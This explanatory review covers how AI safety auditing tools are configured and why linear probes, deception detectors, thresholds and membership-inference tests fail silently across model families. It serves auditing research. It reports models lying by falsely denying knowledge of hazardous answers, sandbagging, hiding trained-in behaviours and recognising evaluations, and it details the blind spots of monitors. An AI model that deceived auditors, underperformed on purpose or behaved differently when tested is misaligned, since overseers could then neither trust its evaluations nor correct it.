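# Settings of AI safety auditing tools and why they fail across model families

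## What auditing tools measure and how their settings are chosen

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe a safety audit of an AI model as third-party verification of the developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. They want auditors to have access to non-public information, including the model's internals. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, describes a more modest role for outside assessment. Its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) treats such assessment as a way to build confidence in safety claims and to add independence and expertise, alongside the developer's internal testing.

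Auditors do much of their technical work with tools, and every tool has settings (hyperparameters) that the auditor chooses before running it. Typically, a researcher picks these values on one or two models and publishes the tool, and other people then reuse the values on other models. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share an architecture and a training recipe, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. A setting that works for one family can leave the tool unable to detect anything in another, and the tool may still return a number that looks normal.

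### Why auditors do more than ask

The easiest way to examine a model is to question it and read its replies, but the replies alone cannot always show whether it is lying. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as a statement the model asserts but believes to be false, and its belief as what it consistently asserts when it is not pressured to lie. For one of the paper's datasets, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was asked whether it knew the answers to hazardous questions. In 190 cases it replied with exactly the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." Other tests had shown that it did know the answer in 78 of those cases, while in the other 112 the denial was honest.

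Models can also recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 showed significant rates of awareness that it was being evaluated, which it did not always put into words. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its good answers in the test are weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

*AuditBench* (2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models that researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours, with 14 different behaviours across the set. Tools that used only the model's replies did best overall, but tools that used the model's internals helped on some targets.

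### Activations, token probabilities and access

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every vector based on the text before it. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next.

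Many tools start from one of these two quantities. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, say deception, off an activation $h$ by computing a score

$$s = w \cdot h + b,$$

where the researcher has fitted the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on examples with known labels. A membership inference attack, which tests whether a given text was in the training data, usually works from token probabilities instead, since models tend to give higher probability to text they trained on.

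The tools an auditor can run depend on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) contrasts black-box access, where the auditor sends queries and sees outputs, with white-box access to weights, activations and gradients (the rates at which an output changes as numbers inside the model change). White-box access allows stronger attacks, closer interpretation and further training of the model. Some developers release token probabilities without releasing weights, which gives auditors a level of access between the two. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, but leaves open when an auditor needs more.

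### Four kinds of setting

Location settings determine which layer and token the tool reads. In *MECHAUDIT-40*, Guo, Shi and colleagues compared activations from attacked and clean versions of the same tasks in five models with 25 to 49 recorded layers. The difference typically peaked 46% of the way through the Llama model, 62% through the DeepSeek model, and between 91% and 95% through the Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS models. An auditor who found the best layer on Llama and used the same relative depth on Qwen would read far from the peak. But a change of layer need not affect every measurement. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) repeated its probe measurements at half, three-quarters and full depth on nine models, and only one of twelve comparisons with the final layer showed a measurable difference.

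Scale is a matter of size relative to the data. Steering, for instance, means changing a model's behaviour while it runs, often by adding a vector to its activations. A vector of length 8 nearly swamps an activation of length 10 and hardly disturbs one of length 400. Noise levels have the same problem. So does the width of a kernel, a function that measures how similar two data points are. The common Gaussian kernel is

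$$k(a,b) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

and its width $\sigma$ decides how close two points must be to count as alike. With $\sigma$ far below the typical distance between points, every point resembles only itself; with $\sigma$ far above it, all points look the same. Either way the kernel has stopped carrying information about the data.

A cut-off is the score above which a detector raises an alarm. The usual method is to run the detector on harmless prompts and pick the score that only a small share of them, perhaps 5%, exceed.

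Search effort is the number of trials the auditor runs. If a model shows a bad behaviour with probability $p$ in each reply, the chance of seeing it in none of $N$ independent replies is $(1-p)^N$. For a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 replies, 3,000 samples leave a 5% chance of missing it. If another model shows it once in 10,000 replies, the same number of samples leaves a 74% chance of missing it.

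Researchers choose these values in different ways. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) ran every experiment on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and lists this among its limitations. Others use a rule instead of a fixed number. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) read all six of their models at 60% of depth, so they never tuned the layer on the model under test. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reads six fixed fractions of depth and divides each activation by the typical activation size at that layer, measured on 512 training examples. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026), a study of grammar across languages, also sets its steering strength based on the size of the activations. Such rules adapt to a new model, but whether 60% is a good depth there has to be tested.

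Even a random seed can act as a setting. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) re-ran MTK, a detector of jailbreaks (prompts built to get a model past its own refusals). MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, and the seed affects which reference prompts are used, among other things. Of 50 seeds, the one released with the tool ranked first on three models and second on the fourth. They do not infer why the developers chose those seeds, but someone who reads only the released result sees close to the tool's best performance.

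### AUROC and the copied threshold

A detector's true-positive rate is the share of real cases it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Both rates depend on the detector's cut-off. Evaluators often choose the cut-off that gives a fixed false-positive rate, such as 5% or 1%, and report the true-positive rate at that cut-off.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. It can be calculated without choosing a cut-off. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value well below 0.5 means the detector tends to score negatives above positives.

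Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can stay high while a threshold fails. Suppose a probe on model A gives ten harmless prompts the scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and gives ten harmful prompts the scores 8.5, 11, 12 and so on up to 19. The harmful prompt scores higher in 98 of the 100 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.98. The auditor sets the alarm at 9.5 and copies it to two models on which the same probe's scores come out smaller or larger throughout:

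| Model | Scores compared with A | AUROC | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | same | 0.98 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| B | one third | 0.98 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| C | double | 0.98 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

On model C the auditor would soon notice the flood of alarms. Model B produces a clean report.

Recalibrating the threshold on the model being audited helps, but a high AUROC still does not guarantee detection. Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on real users' prompts to Llama-3, with a 5% false-positive budget. Against one family of attacks, which append an adversarial suffix to the request, the AUROC was 0.918, but the detector caught only 0.2% of the attack prompts. This can happen because attacks may score higher than most harmless prompts and still fall below the threshold. If every attack scores above 92% of harmless prompts but below the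 top 5%, the AUROC is 0.92 and the true-positive rate is zero. On Llama-2, most of the same attacks scored just below the threshold, and detection rose from 11.4% to 100% as the actual false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A deception probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) was similarly sensitive to the threshold. Its AUROC was 0.979, and it caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-positive budget but 18.9% at 1%.

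Tehabsim and colleagues distinguish these operating-point failures from ranking failures, where the detector does not rank attacks above harmless prompts. Moving the cut-off can make a detector that ranks well usable, with some increase in false alarms, but it does not help one that ranks at random.

Thresholds also depend on the harmless data used to set them. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for 5% false alarms on a curated set of instructions, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' prompts, depending on the model. Alpman and Altun set a threshold for 5% false alarms on one dataset of harmless prompts and tested it on another. Probes moved between models gave 31% false alarms and probes that stayed on their own model gave 27%, so most of the excess came from the change of data rather than the change of model. Tools that check only outputs have the same weakness.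 In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a text-similarity check that raised no alarms in calibration flagged 7.8% of one model's replies to new legitimate tasks and 35.9% of another's.

A tool's location and cut-off can each be wrong independently. On the hazardous-question dataset, Al Zami and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.12 for a benchmark's lie probe at layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which means it usually ranked honest answers above lies. A probe trained the same way at the middle layer was good at ranking lies above honest answers, but it flagged none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

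### How model families differ

Depth and width are the easiest differences between models to see. Alpman and Altun's six models have between 32 and 48 layers, and their activations have between 2,560 and 4,096 numbers. Layer 20 is 63% of the way through the shallowest model and 42% of the way through the deepest. A mismatch in width is at least easy to notice, because a probe with 2,560 weights cannot multiply a vector of 4,096 numbers.

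Activation sizes can differ between models without warning, and Guo and colleagues had to standardise their measurements against harmless examples from each model separately. Tokenizers, which cut text into tokens, also differ, so an instruction such as "score the least likely fifth of the tokens" picks out different pieces of the same sentence in different model families. Training methods matter even when the architecture is the same. *AuditBench* found that results from models trained in one way to hide a behaviour often failed to carry over to models trained in other ways. The largest difference is in modality, the kind of data a model handles. A diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step, has no next-token probabilities, so a test built on them needs a substitute with its own settings.

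A tool that works well on one model can do poorly on another with the same number of layers. Tehabsim and colleagues ran an adapted version of HiddenDetect, another jailbreak detector, over layers 16 to 29 of four 32-layer models. Its mean AUROC was 0.893 on Llama-2 and 0.930 on Vicuna, which is a further-trained Llama-2, but only 0.591 on Llama-3 and 0.626 on Mistral, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Because they tried only one range of layers, the results don't show whether the tool was badly set for Llama-3 or would fail on it at any layer.

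A tool can also lose only part of its accuracy when it uses a location chosen for another model. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) transferred a score that predicts model errors from Qwen to Gemma. The AUROC was 0.811 when both models used the layers chosen for Qwen and 0.900 when each used its own. The second figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers had used Gemma's past results to choose its layers.

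### Silent failure and the null result

An auditing tool can fail loudly, by crashing or returning an obviously wrong number, or silently, by losing its power to detect while still returning a plausible result with no error or warning. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) make this distinction for audits of safety benchmarks in *Auditing the Audit*, and they had a silent failure in their own scoring script. The script requested probabilities for only the most likely tokens. When the answer tokens were not among them, each came back as minus infinity, and the measured effect of changing the question's wording dropped to exactly zero. The researchers had introduced the fault while fixing another, and found it only by inspecting the underlying probabilities.

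An audit result of zero findings is dangerous because people take it as reassurance, even though a broken tool on a faulty model can produce the same report as a working tool on a clean one. A false alarm usually leads someone to check again, whereas a report of no findings tends to end the investigation.

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, nearly published three such reports. They were auditing correctness rather than dangerous behaviour, checking that language models that write from left to right do not let later tokens influence earlier positions. They ran each model on two sequences that differed only in the last token and compared the activations at all earlier positions, where any difference would reveal a leak. Three models of the Falcon-H1 family showed a difference of exactly zero at every layer. Kim and colleagues then ran a positive control, a case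 where the fault is known to be present, by planting 24 leaks in each model. The test found none of the leaks planted in the Falcon-H1 models, although it had located every one in eight other models. As loaded on their machines, the Falcon-H1 models gave identical, normal-looking outputs whatever the input, so the zero differences were not evidence of whether the models leak.

The same audit used sequences of 48 tokens, a badly chosen length that Kim and colleagues had inherited and never justified. Some models process text in chunks, and a sequence shorter than one chunk never runs the code that joins chunks together. With longer sequences, they found real leaks that a 48-token test would have missed. The leaks start at token 128 in Nemotron-H and at token 256 in Zamba2, both released models.

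## Linear probes moved from one language model to another

A linear probe takes little compute to build and run, but someone has to choose its layer, token, penalty and threshold.

### How a probe is built

Suppose an auditor wants a probe that recognises harmful requests. They label a few hundred prompts as harmful or harmless and run them through the model. For each prompt, they save the activation at one layer and one token, often the last, as a vector $h$. They then look for a direction $w$ along which the two groups of vectors separate.

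The simplest choice is the difference of means, also called mean-shift:

$$w = \mu_1 - \mu_0,$$

where $\mu_1$ is the average activation of the harmful prompts and $\mu_0$ that of the harmless ones. This has nothing to tune. Logistic regression instead searches for the $w$ and $b$ that bring

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

close to 1 on the harmful prompts and close to 0 on the harmless ones, with a penalty on large weights. The strength of the penalty, called the regularisation, is a setting. Researchers usually pick it by cross-validation: they fit the probe at several strengths on part of the labelled data and keep the strength that does best on the rest.

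Finally, the auditor sets the threshold on harmless text, as for any other detector.

The auditor can repeat these steps on a new model with the old settings or try to transfer $w$ itself. Copying $w$ unchanged doesn't work even between models of equal width, because the 700th number in an activation doesn't mean the same thing in different models.

### Layer numbers and relative depth

In a model with $L$ layers, counting from zero, the 60% rule that Alpman and Altun use picks layer

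$$\ell = \mathrm{round}(0.6\,L) - 1.$$

This gives layer 21 for Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, and layer 28 for Gemma-4-12B, which has 48. An auditor who copied 21 from Qwen to Gemma would read the 22nd of 48 layers, about 46% of the way through, and the code would run without an error.

How much the choice of layer matters depends on the property being probed. When Alpman and Altun repeated their experiments at half depth, the AUROC after transfer to another model barely changed for probes that recognise harmful requests (0.978 to 0.972), but fell from 0.824 to 0.667 for probes that recognise true statements. They read both models at half depth, so this isn't an exact test of copying a layer number, but it shows that moving a probe by a tenth of the model's depth can remove about half of its advantage over guessing.

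Matching layers by relative depth assumes that the property is most readable at a similar depth in both models. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, violates this assumption. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Nguyen and colleagues trained six probes for it on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The best four were at layers 23 and 24 of 80, with AUROCs of up to 0.829. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary, Su and colleagues compared four model families, reporting the best layer as a share of depth, and found that the probes' signal rose predictably with model size.

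Manek (2026) disputes this in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, after testing more sizes within each family. Manek built difference-of-means probes from 203 prompt pairs and tested every layer on 400 items, half evaluations and half ordinary use.

| Model | Depth of the best layer | AUROC at that layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 33% | 0.711 |
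| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 96% | 0.791 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 97% | 0.792 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56% | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2% | 0.754 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 3% | 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 89% | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0.660 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 30% | 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 0.873 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43% | 0.694 |

An auditor who tuned the probe's depth on the 3B Qwen model and reused it on the 14B one would place the probe at the wrong end of the network, even though both models belong to the same family. Some of this difference in the best depth may be due to chance. With 200 items of each kind, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.02, so if several layers perform about equally well, chance determines which one scores highest.

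The 14B result is also odd. That model has 48 layers, so a depth of 2% is the first layer. Manek reads activations just before each layer's attention step, which passes information between tokens. In the first layer, each token's activations therefore contain no information about the other tokens, and the probe's average score can depend only on which words the prompt contains. For this model, a difference in vocabulary seems a likelier explanation than Manek's tentative suggestion that larger models represent the distinction more abstractly.

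Manek's figures show the best layer but not how much worse a probe does at other layers. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) reports the AUROC at each layer for six models. In Gemma 3-4B it was 0.75 at layer 13, 0.44 at layers 12 and 14, and 0.72 at layer 15, so an auditor who missed layer 13 by one would do slightly worse than guessing. In another of the six models, three layers had an AUROC of 0.22. Probes at these layers separate the two groups rather well but with the sign reversed. Flipping the sign would give 0.78, better than any other layer of that model, but an auditor who picks the layer with the highest AUROC would pass over all three.

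A token position that works for one model can also fail for another. When Singh and Chaudhary took the activation at a fixed position near the end of the text, it often came from a padding token or the end-of-sequence marker. These tokens have activations too, so the probe still returned a score. Singh and Chaudhary fixed this by choosing the position for each model, using the third token from the end for Gemma and Llama and the second from the end for Phi-3.

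### Rotating a probe into another model

Alpman and Altun tested whether a probe's direction can move to a model for which the auditor has no labelled examples. They used two Qwen models, two Gemma models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Pairing each model as the source of a probe with each of the other five as the target gives 30 directed pairs.

The method needs some text that both models can read, but no labels. Alpman and Altun ran 600 ordinary sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset through both models. These anchor sentences give two matrices of activations, $A$ for the source model and $B$ for the target, with one row per sentence. After subtracting each model's average, they looked for the rotation $R$ that best lays one cloud of points over the other:

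$$\min_R \;\lVert A R^{\top} - B \rVert_F .$$

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. The rotation can turn or reflect the cloud of points but not stretch it, so it preserves the distances and angles between them. When the two models differ in width, the rotation acts within the space the anchors span, which has at most 599 dimensions. The probe for the new model is $Rw$.

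To compare results across tasks, Alpman and Altun measured how much of a probe's advantage over guessing survives the move:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{transferred}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{native}} - 0.5},$$

where the native probe is one trained directly on the target model. On properties of the input, mean-shift probes kept nearly everything. For harmful requests the AUROC was 0.98 both before and after. For XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts mixed with safe ones that resemble them, it was 0.97 against 0.98 for the native probe. For telling hard maths problems from easy ones, it was 0.78 against 0.79. Retention across these three tasks was between 94% and 99.5%, and for true statements it was 86%. These figures come from the 12 pairs among the Qwen and Gemma models. The 18 pairs involving Llama or OLMo gave between 87% and 99% on the same four tasks.

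So a probe can move between families with little loss, at least for models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, the range tested. But an auditor who chose the map between models by how well it fits the anchor sentences would pick the wrong one. Alpman and Altun also tried more flexible maps that can stretch the space, such as ridge regression. Ridge matched the anchor sentences better than the rotation did (an average cosine similarity of 0.71 against 0.60), but its probes transferred worse (an average AUROC of 0.85 against 0.88). Most of the variation in ordinary prose lies along a few directions. A flexible map fits those directions well and shrinks the others, including some that the probe needs.

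The choice of anchor text also affects how well a probe transfers. Alpman and Altun trained a logistic probe on one collection of prompt injections (instructions hidden in text to hijack a model) and tested it on another. The transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.835 with anchors from the reading-comprehension set and 0.944 with the same number of anchors drawn from prose, code, dialogue and several languages.

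Alpman and Altun recommend training a new probe on the new model, rather than moving the old one, if the original labelled prompts are still available. A probe moved from a single model did as well as one trained on the target model with between 4 or fewer and 57 labelled examples, depending on the task. Many auditors could label that many examples by hand.

### Regularisation chosen on the source model

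Mean-shift probes transferred as well as logistic ones or better on all four of these tasks, although logistic regression is the more sophisticated method. To find out why, Alpman and Altun built a family of probes that runs from one extreme to the other. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the difference of means and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the activations within each class, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Then

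$$\Sigma(\gamma) = (1-\gamma)\,\Sigma + \gamma\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I, \qquad w(\gamma) = \Sigma(\gamma)^{-1}\Delta\mu ,$$

where $d$ is the width of the activation and $I$ the identity matrix. At $\gamma = 1$ the covariance shrinks to the same value in every direction, and $w$ points along the difference of means. Near $\gamma = 0$, the probe divides the difference in each direction by the variance there, so it puts heavy weight on directions in which activations hardly vary.

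Suppose the class means differ by 2 in one direction, where the variance is 4, and by 0.5 in a second direction, where the variance is 0.04. With no shrinkage, the weights are 2/4 = 0.5 and 0.5/0.04 = 12.5, so the second direction gets 25 times the weight of the first. With full shrinkage, the first gets four times the weight of the second. The unshrunk weights make sense on the source model because the class means are 2.5 standard deviations apart in the second direction and only one apart in the first.

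These low-variance directions don't carry over between models. Alpman and Altun found that they line up much less well than high-variance directions. The probe's weights on them are also unreliable within a single model. When Alpman and Altun split the training data in half and fitted a probe on each half at $\gamma = 0.3$, the two probe directions were nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity between 0.07 and 0.18. At $\gamma = 1$, the similarity was between 0.78 and 0.97.

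Cross-validation on the source model tends to choose too weak a penalty for transfer, because it measures performance only on that model. After transfer, logistic probes tuned this way reached 0.91 on XSTest and 0.70 on the maths task, while mean-shift probes reached 0.97 and 0.78. Part of the XSTest gap is due to a change of dataset. The probes were trained on JailbreakBench, and tuned logistic probes lost some accuracy on XSTest even on their own source model.

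The conflict is clearest in the task of recognising true statements. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 1 lowered the AUROC on the probe's own model from 0.93 to 0.87 and raised it slightly on other models. More training data made the conflict worse. At $\gamma = 0.1$, going from 30 to 300 labelled examples raised the AUROC on the probe's own model from 0.83 to 0.89, while the transferred AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.62.

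### Sycophancy and relative representations

Whether a prompt elicits sycophancy depends on the model, whereas a harmful request is harmful whichever model reads it. Alpman and Altun counted a prompt as positive if the model changed its answer to agree with the user's stated opinion. Between the probes' original model and another model, AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic probes and from 0.78 to 0.71 for mean-shift probes.

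Probes do worse on a new model in large part because the models give in to users on different prompts. A pair of models agreed on 78% of the labels, so even a perfect detector of sycophancy in Qwen would be wrong about Gemma fairly often. Alpman and Altun estimate that this disagreement explains 64% of the drop for logistic probes and 31% for mean-shift probes, and that the rest comes from the probe's direction transferring poorly. These estimates are rough because the test covered only 32 claims and four models. Changing the layer or penalty cannot fix the part of the drop caused by differing labels, so the auditor would have to observe how the new model behaves.

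Relative representations avoid the need for a rotation by describing each prompt through its similarity to the anchor sentences. With 600 anchors, every model turns a prompt into 600 cosine similarities, and a probe fitted on those numbers can in principle run on any model. Alpman and Altun tried this on prompt injections. The median AUROC after transfer was 0.94 when the test prompts resembled the training prompts, but it fell to 0.43, worse than guessing, on the other collection of injections. Changing the settings could partly repair this collapse.

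The result was low because the average activation of the anchors wasn't subtracted before the similarities were computed. Without this step, called centring, the similarities depend on where each model's activations sit relative to zero, and the sign of the probe can flip from one family to another. Centring raised the result to 0.61, still far below the 0.85 of a rotated probe. The uncentred version scored 0.94 on familiar prompts, so an auditor who checked it on those would have had no reason to doubt it.

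### Benign text and the threshold

Alpman and Altun's probes, both native and transferred, gave false alarms on around 30% of XSTest's safe prompts instead of the intended 5%. This happened because the threshold was set using harmless prompts from a prompt-injection dataset. XSTest's safe prompts look much more like unsafe prompts than those do, so more of them scored above the threshold.

The remedy is to set the threshold on the kind of text the probe will be used on. Alpman and Altun split XSTest's 250 safe prompts in half, set the threshold on one half, measured false alarms on the other, and repeated this 100 times. The typical false-alarm rate fell to 5.0%. Only about six of the 125 calibration prompts determine the threshold, so an unlucky split could still give a rate of around 10%.

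But a probe can meet its target false-alarm rate without detecting unsafe prompts. If the threshold is set for 5% false alarms and the calibration and test prompts come from the same source, about 5% of the test prompts will exceed it even if the score is random noise. At this setting, transferred mean-shift probes caught 81% of the unsafe prompts and transferred logistic probes caught 51%. A multi-layer version of relative representations, with logistic probes, caught 6%, about what random flagging would catch. All of these probes would pass a false-alarm check, so telling them apart requires a positive control of prompts known to be unsafe.

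### Deception probes beyond the model they came from

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known deception probe, which was tested on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* (2026). The training data pair instructions to be honest or deceptive with the openings of simple factual statements, and the probe learns from the last five tokens of each opening. It reads a single layer and, at run time, averages its score over all the tokens of a reply. Its threshold is meant to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

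Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at this threshold. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the figure only by copying what appears to be a mistake in the released code. The code took the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled over all replies, instead of averaging the scores within each reply and taking the 99th percentile of those averages. With the calculation corrected, the probe caught 73.2%. The correct threshold must therefore be higher than the one in the code, and the original threshold must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies. The problem was not visible in the headline result and was found through the attempt to replicate it.

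Cooney and colleagues then tested the method on 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. For each model they trained a new probe and used 3,000 held-out examples to search again for the best layer, classifier and regularisation. On models prompted to lie, the median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest replies) was 0.84. Lies from more capable models were, if anything, easier to detect. The method therefore works on many models besides Llama, provided the auditor retunes it for each one.

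The results were much worse on 13 Qwen models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, close to guessing. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still ranked many lies above honest replies, and a better threshold than the one from Alpaca would recover some of the lost accuracy. The layer may also be wrong, since the search for it used prompted lies. But the probe also did badly when Cooney and colleagues only prompted a model to keep the gender secret, which suggests that it had learned something narrower than lying.

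Cooney and colleagues report similar results from other tests. *Liars' Bench* (2025) found near-chance results for such probes in many settings, and another study found that they did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Cooney and colleagues also warn that some models in earlier tests may not have been lying, because nobody had shown that they believed the opposite of what they said. A probe that does not flag such a model as lying could be correct.

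A probe can also fail to generalise to new data on the same model. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tested a probe at layer 15 of a Llama model, the layer that had transferred best between kinds of deception in earlier work on that model. Trained on role-played deception, the probe had an AUROC of 0.874 on one insider-trading dataset, 0.706 on another and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. A probe trained on the sandbagging examples themselves reached 0.869 at the same layer, so the information was there, but the first probe had learned the wrong direction for detecting sandbagging. An auditor who saw 0.606 on a new model might blame the change of model for a loss caused by the change of data.

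The token a probe reads can matter more than the model or the layer. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, studied lies that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct told without being instructed to. At layer 35, a probe had an AUROC of 0.981 on the reply tokens but 0.604 on the last prompt token. Alpman and Altun read the last prompt token, which makes sense for detecting a property of the prompt. An auditor who reused that setting to look for uninstructed lies would find very little, even on the right model at a good layer.

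*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a deception probe itself can transfer between model families. Three small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B, each answered 24 factual questions both honestly and, in a role-play, falsely. The probes used relative representations with 48 anchors, taken at 65% of each model's depth and standardised for each model. Probes trained on one model and tested on another had AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.98, with a mean of 0.933. When the new model also lied in a different format, a bluffing game, the mean was still 0.821.

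But the prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest ones, so a probe could score well by detecting length. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler until the lengths matched. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 held up, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer involving Phi-3 collapsed or reversed. From Qwen to Phi-3, the AUROC fell from 0.96 before padding to nearly 0 after it, which means the probe still separated the two groups almost perfectly but labeled honest answers as lies and lies as honest. The filler had an unusually large effect on Phi-3's activations, so Nyoma could not tell whether the earlier success on that model had depended on length or the padding had distorted the measurement. An auditor with a few known lies and known honest answers from Phi-3 would spot the reversal at once, but an auditor without them would flag honest answers as lies.

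## Membership inference, from text models to image and multimodal models

A membership inference attack usually needs only token probabilities, unlike a linear probe. The auditor uses them to compute a score for an item, such as a news article or a photograph, and concludes that the item was in the training data if the score passes a threshold. The test is useful to copyright holders, privacy regulators, people who suspect that a model was trained on benchmark questions, and people who want to check that a developer has made a model unlearn something.

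The best-known membership inference test for text has one main setting, k, and its developers chose the value using a single Llama model. Researchers have since run the test on other language models and on models that describe or generate images. It often does little better than guessing on these models, but a badly chosen k explains only a small part of the problem.

### The loss test and Min-K%

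The simplest test uses the loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the text's tokens. For a text $x$ with $N$ tokens,

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

Training lowers a model's loss on its training texts, so a low loss counts as evidence of membership. But a competent model also gives a low loss to simple or repetitive text that it never trained on. Some tests correct for how predictable the text is by subtracting a second model's loss on the same text, or by dividing the loss by the text's size after zlib compression.

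Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed scoring only the least likely tokens. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives a very low probability, and that a training text contains fewer of them. If $S_k(x)$ is the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, the score is

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|S_k(x)|}\sum_{i \in S_k(x)} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

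and a score closer to zero points to membership.

Suppose a text has ten tokens with log-probabilities of −0.1, −0.2, −0.3, −0.5, −0.8, −1.0, −1.5, −2.0, −4.0 and −6.0. At k = 20%, the score is the average of the two lowest values, −5.0. At k = 50%, it is the average of the five lowest, −2.9. At k = 100%, it is −1.64, the negative of the loss. A threshold chosen at one k therefore can't be used at another.

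Changing k can also change which of two texts looks more like training data. If a second text's five lowest log-probabilities are −2.5, −3.0, −3.5, −4.5 and −4.5, it scores −4.5 at k = 20%, which is higher than the first text's score, and −3.6 at k = 50%, which is lower.

A later variant, Min-K%++, allows for the fact that some positions in a text are harder to predict than others. It standardises each log-probability before picking the lowest k%:

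$$z_i = \frac{\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over every token in the vocabulary at position $i$, weighted by each token's probability. A log-probability of −4.0 is above the mean where many words were possible ($\mu_i = -5$ and $\sigma_i = 1$ give $z_i = 1$) and well below it where the model strongly expected another word ($\mu_i = -0.5$ and $\sigma_i = 1$ give $z_i = -3.5$). The calculation needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that closed models such as GPT-3 do not provide this.

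### How the developers chose k

Shi and colleagues tried k = 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on a held-out validation set with one model, which they call LLaMA-60B (presumably the 65-billion-parameter Llama in their results). The best value was 20, and they used it in all their experiments without further tuning.

On the paper's own benchmark, the value carried over well across two Llama models and one model each from the Pythia, GPT-NeoX and OPT families. Min-K% beat the loss test on all five models, with an average AUROC of 0.72 against 0.67.

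Other developers have chosen settings for their tests separately for each model family. *Gap-K%* (2026) sets the window size of a related test to six for Llama-based models and three for all others, because those values gave stable and nearly optimal results within each family. Apart from Llama-based models, its main comparison covered only Pythia and Mamba, so an auditor of a Qwen model would have little reason to trust either value.

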